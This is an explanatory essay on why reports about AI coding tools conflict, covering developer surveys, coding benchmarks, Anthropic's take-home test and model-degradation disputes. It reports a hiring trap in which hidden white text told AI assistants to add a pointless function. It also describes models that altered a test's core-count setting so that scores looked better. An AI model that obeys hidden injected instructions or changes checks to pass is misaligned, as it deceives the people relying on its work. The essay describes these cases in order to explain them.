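# Conflicting reports about AI coding tools, and how coding benchmarks mislead

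## What people mean when they say AI can or cannot write software

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test software from instructions in ordinary language. Each is built around a model, a trained AI system that produces text and code and is released in versions, such as Claude Opus 4.5. A model on its own only returns text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, limits and tools, so that it can open files, run commands and receive error messages. A model that works this way over many steps with little supervision is called a coding agent. The same model can perform noticeably better or worse in a different harness. Programmers have disagreed about the value of these tools since they first appeared, and still disagree now that the tools are far more capable.

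At one end of the range, Jason McCreary, who has programmed for 25 years, has AI write his code and tests and review proposed changes, and he barely looks at the code himself (*I don't write code anymore*, McCreary 2026). At the other end, Brett, who has programmed for 20 years, gave up AI in August 2026 after using it for about a year (*I'm done using AI*, Brett Codes 2026). He had found an early autocomplete tool "distracting and basically useless", and he had seen a chatbot lead a colleague to look for a version of a software library that did not exist.

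The two are not perfect opposites, though. Brett says he stopped because of the harm to the environment, to society and to his own mental health, not because the tools wasted his time. Someone can think the tools work and still refuse to use them, and much of the public argument confuses whether they work with whether to use them.

The work McCreary has handed over is ordinary for a coding agent in late 2026. An agent can take a written request, find the relevant files in a project, change them, run the tests, fix what fails and submit a pull request, which is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the project. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of people used agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google gave that figure in April for code that AI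 generated and engineers approved. Respondents to a survey by the company Sonar estimated that AI accounted for 42% of their own code in 2025. These numbers are less far apart than they look, because Google's covers one company's new code, while Sonar's is a self-estimate for an earlier year that also counts code AI "significantly assisted". Neither number measures how long the work took.

### What the surveys found

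Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest of the recent surveys. Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses, and 14,428 people answered its question about attitudes to AI tools. Of these, 62% were favourable, 21.5% (about 3,100 people) were unfavourable, and most of the rest were neutral. Among daily users, 71% were favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Daily use may win people over, or people who dislike the tools may simply not use them every day.

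Stack Overflow reports that the share of survey respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% a year later. The 87% combines four answers, including "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only". The 31% appears to come from a question with different answer options. If so, much of the rise is due to the change in the question. Among the individual answers in the later survey, 48% trust the output when they can easily check it, 12% do not trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trust it for important work decisions.

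DORA, then a Google Cloud research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). About 90% used AI at work, and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. But only 24% trusted it "a lot" or more, while 30% trusted it a little or not at all, according to Salva's *How are developers using AI?* (2025). They answered in June and July 2025, before McCreary had seriously begun using AI, so the results are a poor guide to opinion about current agents.

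Individual developers also report both benefits and annoyances. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 66% said they were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right, while 69% agreed, in answers about agents, that their productivity had gone up. A developer whose tool saves an hour of typing but adds twenty minutes of repairs can truthfully give both answers.

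None of these surveys can give the true balance of opinion in the profession. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that respondents choose to take part. The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people, tasks or reports observed differ systematically from those left out. In 2026 Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession, which makes the results harder to compare with those of earlier years.

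Surveys of time saved disagree on the trend. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. *AI in engineering* (2026), by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, shows developers reporting larger savings every quarter. Different samples may explain some of this. Developers who have used AI daily for a year may also no longer have a clear idea of how long the work would take without it, which would make their estimates of hours saved guesses.

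### Four claims that sound like one

When people say that AI can or can't write software, they may be talking about whether a model can do a given task alone, whether a tool makes them faster, whether a tool has improved or worsened, or whether a firm ships more software. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

An evaluator can test whether a model can do a task alone by giving it the task without any help and checking the result. One success shows that the model can do the task, but its answers can differ between runs, so measuring how often it succeeds takes many runs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the same model might succeed with clearer instructions or in a better harness.

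A developer who says "it makes me faster" is comparing the time a job took with AI to the time it would have taken without. Nobody does the same job twice from scratch, so the second time has to be remembered or guessed, and developers in a 2025 trial were wrong even about whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down. The proper remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people get the tool. Developers left to choose will give AI the jobs it is good at, and those jobs might have gone quickly anyway. Few teams have evidence of this kind. GitKraken's *Your agents write more code. What happened to your DORA metrics?* (2026) cites a survey of 554 developers and engineering leaders in which 84% said AI made them more productive, but only 20% could measure it. GitKraken sells a product for measuring this, so it has a commercial interest in reporting the gap.

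A model may also do a task well on its own without saving its user any time, if reading and checking the code takes as long as writing it would have. This is probably why so many of Stack Overflow's survey respondents say their trust depends on how easily they can check the result.

Testing a claim that a tool has got worse or better requires running the same tasks in the same way at two dates, often enough to average out luck. Ordinary use doesn't control for any of this. As users gain confidence, they start asking for harder things. The company behind the tool can also change the harness but not the model, or the model but not the harness, and a user who notices a difference can't tell which changed.

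Whether a firm ships more software is a question about finished work. Capella Sánchez (2026), in *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, offers more evidence on this than most enthusiasts do. At the software company Filestage, where Elio Capella Sánchez works, merged pull requests rose from around 200 to 300 a month with no increase in bug reports, which makes it less likely that the team is just merging more bad code. But this is a before-and-after comparison at a single company, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of hiring or of splitting work into smaller pull requests. Capella Sánchez grants that such counts are an incomplete measure. Better evidence would track working features and failures over time, and compare teams that adopted the tools with similar teams that didn't.

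Results also depend on when productivity is measured. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DORA report of May 2026 describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months after adoption, followed by a rise. A firm that measured in the second month could accurately report a loss. Faster individual work may also not lead to faster releases. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in Confident Commit, the newsletter of the build-and-test company CircleCI, finds that teams are starting much more work than at the beginning of the year, but most are shipping no faster.

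### What a report usually leaves out

Even when two developers make the same claim, they may be describing different things. Six details would usually be enough to tell, but casual reports tend to omit most of them.

- The model's version, and the date. In late 2025 McCreary trusted AI only with tedious snippets, which he copied across by hand, and when he let it into his codebase (the full body of a project's code) it often went wrong. Within a year he had stopped writing code. The same man would have given opposite reports ten months apart.
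- The harness. Brett's "basically useless" referred to an autocomplete feature that guesses the next few lines, which is a very different thing from an agent that runs tests and reacts to the results. Capella Sánchez is more helpful than most on this point: what changed his habits was Claude Opus 4.5 in the harness Claude Code.
- The type of task. In Stack Overflow's 2026 results, 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.
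- Familiarity with the codebase. Someone who has spent years in a project may know at once which line to change, and then there is little time to save. A newcomer could spare a day of reading.
- The effort spent on instructions. For part of 2026 McCreary wrote the tests himself, for normal use and for the awkward cases, and only then told the AI to make them pass. A colleague who types one sentence and hopes is running a different experiment.
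- The standard for "finished". The code may run once in a demonstration, or pass its tests, or satisfy a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a software project accepts. Each of these is harder to reach than the one before.

Developers can disagree completely about an AI tool just because they use it for different types of task. In an invented example, a tool cuts the time for new small projects to a third but lengthens work in a familiar large codebase by 20%. Two developers each have work that would take 10 hours without AI. New projects make up 80% of that time for one developer and 20% for the other, and the rest is work in a familiar large codebase. With the tool, the first developer finishes in about 5 hours, while the second takes slightly more than 10.

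| Hours without AI → with AI | Developer with 80% new projects | Developer with 20% new projects |
|---|---|---|
| New small projects | 8 → 2.7 | 2 → 0.7 |
| Familiar large codebase | 2 → 2.4 | 8 → 9.6 |
| Total | 10 → 5.1 | 10 → 10.3 |

With AI, the first developer's work takes 49% less time and the second's takes 3% more. The first says that the tool has halved the working day, and the second says that it wastes a little time. Both are reporting truthfully about the same tool in the same month. If *p* is the share of new projects, work that takes 10 hours without AI takes 10 × (*p*/3 + 1.2 × (1 − *p*)) hours with it. The break-even point is *p* = 3/13, or about 23%, which is just above the second developer's share. The average for the two developers is 7.7 hours, which describes neither of them. The second developer could reduce the total to 8.7 hours by using AI only for new projects.

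### How a coding benchmark grades a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with one way of scoring them, so anyone can use it to compare models on equal terms. Benchmarks therefore seem to offer a way to settle conflicting claims about AI coding tools. They most directly test the claim that a model can do a given task alone.

Many coding benchmarks draw on the history of real software projects. The designers pick a bug that a programmer once fixed and restore the code to its state just before the fix. Working inside a harness, the model gets this old code and a description of the problem, and it edits the files until it ends its attempt. The benchmark then checks the change by running hidden tests, which are programs the model does not see while working. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass, to show that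 the change broke nothing else. The original programmer's change, called the reference patch, proves that a solution exists, but the model's code need not resemble it. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every required test passes.

A benchmark score depends partly on luck. A confidence interval, conventionally set at the 95% level, gives the range of true scores reasonably compatible with the data. A model that solves 350 of 500 tasks scores 70%, with an interval of roughly 66% to 74%, so a rival's score of 71% is not enough to establish that it is better. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

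The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the tests themselves. A hidden test may require a detail that the task description never mentioned, and so fail a correct solution, or it may check so little that a bad one passes. The other major problem is contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to the benchmark's tasks, their solutions or close variants of them. Because the bugs come from public projects, the fixes are usually public too, and a model trained on a large share of the internet may have had them in its training data. Auditors found this problem with the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

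## Hiring tests that AI models learned to pass

Employers were giving applicants fixed programming tasks long before anyone graded models on benchmarks. Many use take-home tests, which applicants do in their own time, and compare the results. When applicants began handing these tests to AI, employers learned what models could do, often without intending to. Some employers had used similar tests for years, so their accounts also show how a test that once measured programmers' ability well can stop doing so.

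### Calendars and forms

*AI, Interns, and the Changing Face of Frontend Hiring* (2025) comes from a company that had hired final-year college students for five years as front-end interns, who work on the parts of a website or app that people see and click. Applicants had two days to build something like a small calendar or a multi-step form, share the code and put the finished page online. In 2025, every submission appeared to be AI-generated. About 80 to 100 students per college took the test, and the company shortlisted most of them because most submissions were readable, neat and similar. None of the candidates in the first three interviews could answer basic questions about the code they had submitted.

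That company was judging by appearance, but Herval Freire, head of engineering at the start-up maestro.dev, got firmer evidence by setting a trap. Freire asked applicants to build a small web service that answers two kinds of request, and allowed AI as long as they said where they had used it. Freire also hid an instruction in white text on the white page, telling any AI assistant to build a third, pointless function. Orosz (2025) reports in *Tech hiring* that only four of about 20 candidates completed the task. All four submissions contained the pointless function, though three of the candidates had written that they used no AI. Evidently, all four had put the assignment through a model and had not read the result closely, but four submissions are too few to show how common this is.

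Small web tasks were easy for models to pass. Calendars and forms are standard exercises in programming courses, so the internet is full of finished ones, and a model trained on public code has probably seen a great many. Faults in them are also easy to miss. A reviewer with 80 submissions opens each page, clicks a few times and skims the code, and can miss that a calendar puts 29 February in the wrong year or that a form loses the answers from its first page when the user goes back. The intern post mentions no checks for such faults. It is evidence that by 2025 a model could produce web pages good enough to pass a first screening, but not that those pages worked correctly.

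### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

AI models also learned to pass a much harder test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2023 Anthropic was spending far more on computing hardware than before and had too few performance engineers, the people who make programs run faster on it. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance optimisation team, designed the take-home test in two weeks. He described its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026.

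Candidates received a slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume had simulated in Python, and had to make it finish in as few clock cycles, or ticks of the chip, as possible. The chip resembled the accelerators that companies use to train AI models. It could start several instructions in the same cycle, apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and divide work among several cores. The starting code moved a batch of items down a branching tree one step at a time. Candidates had to rearrange the work to keep as much of the chip as possible busy in every cycle. The first version also contained a bug that they had to find before they could begin.

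Hume wanted a problem that did not depend on a single insight, needed no specialist knowledge, and had enough in it to occupy even strong candidates for the full four hours. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI on this one. Hume reasoned that AI would struggle to solve a longer problem completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill.

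The test worked for about a year and a half. About 1,000 candidates completed it, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. One early applicant scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little on their résumés to recommend them. However, these successes were picked out afterwards, and an employer never sees how the applicants it turned down would have done.

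### Three versions in two years

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the four hours.

Much of the problem was still unexplored, so Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the new starting point. The new starting code runs in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the slowest baseline, according to the notes published with the test's public release (Anthropic, 2026). Hume also added features to the chip, removed the multiple cores, which Opus 4 had already mastered, and cut the time limit from four hours to two, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

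Version 2 lasted several months before a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 met the passing threshold in under an hour. After two hours, the model matched the best score any human had reached in that time. That person had used Claude 4 heavily, so the comparison was between a new model and a person working with an older one.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others suggested asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code does alone. But candidates typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would always be catching up with what it had already done. The best strategy might be to watch it work.

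So Hume built a replacement around one of the trickier problems from real work at Anthropic, which was to rearrange a block of data without making memory requests collide. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead, which Hume had not thought of. After Hume ruled out that approach, the model found the best solution only when it had a larger thinking budget. Hume later thought the problem was a poor choice, because engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with it and Claude had plenty of training data to draw on. The calendar task had the same weakness, although this problem came from a field that few programmers enter.

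The version that still worked uses puzzles in the style of games by the studio Zachtronics, where players program with a tiny and awkward set of instructions. Candidates solve each puzzle in as few instructions as possible. Hume supplied no debugging tools, since deciding whether to build some is part of the test. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle. Hume then wrote more puzzles, and colleagues who knew the problem less well confirmed that people could still beat the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. Hume gave up realism to make this test, since nobody at Anthropic does this kind of programming at work.

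Hume kept these puzzles for the hiring test because Opus 4.5 did badly on them, so the model's failure here is a poor guide to how often it would fail at ordinary performance work.

### The cycle counts and the human record

Once version 2 had been beaten, Anthropic released the old test for anyone to try without a time limit. Anthropic's own results came partly from a "test-time compute harness", its term for software that lets a model spend much more computation on a single problem. Outsiders have since added results for newer models. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare ways of organising coding agents. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a public leaderboard, described in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which includes a few model runs for reference.

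| Model | Conditions | Cycles (fewer is better) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session | 1790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in Anthropic's harness | 1487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1363 | Hume |
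| Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent in the CORAL harness | 1350 | Qu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four agents in the CORAL harness | 1103 | Qu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run in Claude Code | 1378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run in Claude Code | 999 | Paradigm |

The figure of 1790 roughly equals the best human performance in two hours. Hume cautioned that people still did better with unlimited time, and that the fastest human solution ever submitted was well ahead of Claude's best, even when Claude used a great deal of computation. But Hume wrote this in January 2026, when Claude's best was 1363.

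Newer models have since gone far below that, and Fable 5's count is 27% lower. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5 has beaten the human record, because the company says only that the record is "substantially better" than 1363 cycles. Other people have published their scores. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) reports 1218 cycles in February. That beat every Claude result then in Anthropic's list but is behind both Fable 5 and the four agents running Opus 4.6. Human experts may still lead with unlimited time, but the January statement is no longer good evidence that they do.

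Paradigm warns that its reference runs are single attempts, so the results may not repeat. The test has also been public since January 2026, and people have written up their solutions, so part of Fable 5's lead may come from having the test or its solutions in its training data.

Very low cycle counts can also come from cheating. On the first day after the release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1300 cycles, all invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic describes how this can happen without obvious intent to cheat. A model writes code to use the several cores the simulator supports, gets no speedup, finds the number of cores set to one, and raises it as if correcting a bug. Anthropic had disabled the extra cores on purpose. A person could then report the score in good faith, unaware that the model had changed the test. Paradigm's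 leaderboard guards against this by running the submitted instructions on its own trusted simulator.

### One hint, and more time to think

Opus 4.5 stopped halfway through its attempt at version 2. It had passed the threshold and concluded, as most people do, that it had reached a limit set by memory. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick for getting around the limit and matched the best human.

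*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* gives an apparent minimum of 2048 cycles for the released version. The program makes 512 lookups, each lookup needs eight loads from memory, and the chip can do two loads per cycle, so the loads take 512 × 8 ÷ 2 = 2048 cycles however a programmer arranges the rest. Opus 4's best result, 2164 cycles, is just above this limit, so Opus 4 may never have got past it.

The program can save time by making fewer lookups. Near the top of the tree an item can only be in a few places, so the program can load the possible values once and pick the right one by calculation. This can replace more than 280 of the 512 lookups. The remaining 232 or so need about 928 cycles of loading, which is why a total below 1000 cycles is possible. The hard part is then keeping the chip's other units evenly busy, since they do the calculations that replace those lookups.

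Someone who ended the session when Opus 4.5 stopped would have correctly reported that it gets stuck where most people do, although an hour later it had equaled the best applicant. Hume's hint contained no method, but it helped because the model learned from it that its argument for stopping was flawed. An engineer with a new problem rarely has anyone to point out such a flaw. It is fair to conclude that Opus 4.5 could find the trick but, in that session, would not have looked for it unprompted. Everyone who tries the public version now gets a similar hint, because Anthropic lists the best counts next to the code.

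The thinking budget also affected the result on the data-rearranging problem. After Hume blocked the shortcut, Opus 4.5 made progress but missed the most efficient solution, and Hume seemed to have a new hiring test. Still doubtful, Hume tried once more with "ultrathink", a Claude Code setting that lets the model reason for longer before it answers, and the same model solved the problem. Without that extra run, Anthropic might have sent applicants a test that its own model could pass.

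Harnesses can matter even more. Qu and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 in OpenEvolve, which chooses earlier solutions by fixed rules and has the model modify them, and the best result was 2740 cycles. The same model reached 1350 in CORAL, where the agent decides what to try and when to test it. When the researchers stopped the agent from keeping notes, the result worsened to 1601. Someone who compared only the 2740 with Opus 4's 2164 would conclude that Claude had got worse over several versions.

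Before treating a model's failure as evidence of a limit on what it can do, an evaluator would have to give it more time to think, try another harness and simply ask it to keep going. Hume does not say how much thinking time Opus 4.5 had when it failed the first puzzle of the current test.

### How a fixed test goes stale

People keep quoting a model's failure after the model has been replaced. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) appeared at the end of October and described Hume's third version as puzzles that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve. That was accurate, but Anthropic had by then released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and a reader could easily think the sentence described Claude's current limits. Hume's account gives no results for these newer models, so they may have solved the puzzles in the third version too. Hume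 ended the January article by wondering how long that version would last.

A test can also become less useful through saturation, as public benchmarks do. Opus 4.5 met the threshold for version 2 in under an hour. A better model might need only ten minutes, but an employer who recorded only "pass" couldn't tell the two apart.

A cycle count stays useful as a test for longer than a pass mark, but it can only fall so far. The best published result fell by about 800 cycles between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and by about 100 between the four Opus 4.6 agents and Fable 5. Each further cycle is harder to remove as a program nears the minimum, so the smaller drop does not mean that progress slowed. Nobody has published what the minimum is.

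Hume's first repair addressed both problems well. Hume started version 2 at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, which removed the part of the test that no longer distinguished between test-takers. The drawback is that scores from the two versions are not comparable, so each repair interrupts the record of progress.

### Why all-or-nothing tests exaggerate jumps

Many take-home tests ask for a finished app, which either works or doesn't. Suppose the app has ten parts, all of which must work, and a model gets each part right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole app works is then *r*¹⁰.

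| Reliability per part | Average number of working parts | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of working parts rises by less than a quarter, while the share of complete passes rises more than sevenfold. An employer who tries each new model on such a test will see models fail nearly every time and then, a few releases later, pass nearly every time. The models will seem to have suddenly learned to program, although they improved only gradually on each part.

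The last column is the relevant one for a customer who needs the whole app. The middle column is more accurate for a developer who will fix whatever is broken, and the 80% model may already save that developer a good deal of work.

Real faults are rarely independent. If a model misunderstands the assignment, several parts may fail together, which makes complete passes at low reliability more common than in the table. If all ten parts always succeeded or failed together, 80% reliability per part would give 80% complete passes, and the exaggeration would disappear. Most real tests probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

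### Valid for people, doubtful for models

A hiring test is valid if the score predicts how well someone will do the job, even if the test doesn't cover the whole job. Hume's test left out most of it, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* lists some of what it lacks as a test of compiler work: the program has no branching control flow, every instruction takes one cycle, and there are no cache effects, the delays that depend on where data sits in memory. The post still describes the challenge as an acceptable stand-in for the real work, and the version without a time limit as preferable.

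A hiring test that measures one skill works for people because those who have that skill tend to have others too. Someone who can speed up an unfamiliar program in two hours has usually spent years debugging and reading other people's code, and has learned to doubt a result that looks too good.

A person's score on the test was some evidence that they had the other skills the job needs, but the same can't be assumed of a model. Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants on the test, and Anthropic kept hiring applicants. According to Hume, its performance engineers now spend most of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and these skills are hard to test objectively in a short time. A model might have them too, but showing that would take separate evidence.

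When a person takes the test with a model's help, the score is hard to interpret even as a measure of the person. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, a newcomer who at first had "no idea what is going on here" reached 1474 cycles by working with an AI chatbot. Anthropic had invited anyone who got below 1487 to send in a CV. The newcomer had used the AI partly as a teacher and may have learned a lot, but Anthropic could not have known that from the score alone.

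Ordinary coding interviews have a similar problem. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, explains why he stopped using them in October 2026. They had been "a weak but useful predictor" of success, but Claude is now better than applicants at small exercises in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Rieseberg adds that the people who achieve most on the team do so regardless of how good they are at such tests. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds, because those people presumably passed a coding interview to get in. Among people who have all passed, differences in score may predict little even if the test screened out unsuitable applicants well.

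*A proposal* (2026), a blog post on hiring junior engineers, notes that the change applied only to Rieseberg's team, though people often described it as a policy for all of Anthropic.

Most employers in the field still use tests and have tried to keep AI out of them. TechSpot cites an October survey by the job site ZipRecruiter of 1,500 employers, in which 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test at the start of an application. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions. In 2025, the design company Canva instead replaced its interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI.

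Another option is a longer, more open task. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week public contest to train the best small language model within tight limits on size and training time. More than 1,000 people took part, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. As with the calendars, a lot of the work looked alike, because many entries were small changes to the current leaders. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. OpenAI still found the contest useful for spotting talent, but it gives no figures on how the people it noticed later performed.

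## Reports that a model has become better or worse

When Hume tested Claude on the hiring task, he knew which version he was running. Most users don't, because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. It can also point an old model name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues questioned ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. It is therefore reasonable for a user to suspect that a model has changed, but hard to check.

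### ChatGPT in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. OpenAI denied degrading it. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. OpenAI still offered both to programmers, so the researchers could ask them the same questions, which users relying on memory could not do.

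One of their tests used 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. They submitted each reply, unedited, to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4 passed 52% of the time in March and 10% in June, and many people took this as proof that it had lost ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. The judge tried to run the marks as part of the program, so the program failed. In a later revision, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code before grading.

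| Share of problems passed | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reply as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, reply as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's score for the same replies falls by 42 points or rises by 18, depending on whether the marks count. The gain is nine problems out of 50, not quite enough to rule out luck.

The other famous result was about prime numbers. In the first version of the study, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of the model nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Because the original list contained only primes, this change in the model's usual answer looked like a severe loss of ability.

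When Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, GPT-4 still fell from 84% to 51%. But they drew those numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Labeling numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84% without any division. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to block this kind of shortcut. Because the shortcut could produce the same score, the 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 had an ability to identify primes that it could later lose. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut, though, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they read closely.

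The model's behavior had changed, though. Both versions were told to reason step by step, but the June version did not follow the instruction, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51%, which suggests that most of the larger drop occurred because the model stopped writing out its steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the episode by distinguishing what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a given request (its behaviour). A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, a long and expensive process that companies don't repeat for an existing model. Companies do regularly redo fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, which shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence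 of lost capability.

This answers the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it doesn't make the users wrong. A program that passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter worked in March but no longer worked in June. Formatting can also produce an apparent gain. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4's score in one harness rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, and in an example that Chen and colleagues examined, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form the harness couldn't read. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

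The distinction is also useful for current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. Two developers can disagree about whether such a model is an improvement even if both describe its behavior accurately.

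### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Many sceptics in 2023 explained the complaints more simply, saying that people notice more flaws once the novelty wears off. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought this more likely than a real decline, though he also complained that OpenAI changed its models without documenting how. By contrast, there were faults when users of Claude began to complain in August 2025, although novelty wearing off would again have been a reasonable guess.

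Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. More complaints followed the next spring, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these complaints to three changes to the product.

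| Fault | Main period | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Poor answers, often for a whole conversation |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of words | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word | From late August 2025, fixed model by model in September | The same request works once and then fails |
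| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster but less careful work |
| After an hour's pause, Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its messages very short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one developer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague got none. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so customers there who saw nothing wrong were also right.

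Anthropic's own tests missed these bugs. According to Anthropic, the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores barely changed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the reports seemed to contradict each other because the bugs had different symptoms. In its incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

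The 2026 faults were in the harness, not the model. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other software, were unaffected. The company's tests again did not reproduce the problem at first. Staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Willison (2026), in a note also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that this wave of complaints "was grounded in real problems".

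Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can't verify that, and the change of 4 March fits that claim poorly. Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program seem frozen, though it knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results. It announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default. Some people who thought they had a worse model could have fixed the problem with one command.

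The dates also show that users could tell little from experience. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three known faults was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. Bad work on 13 April must have had another cause, such as bad luck, a hard task, an old copy of the program or a fault nobody has found. To the user, it would have looked much like bad work on 9 April.

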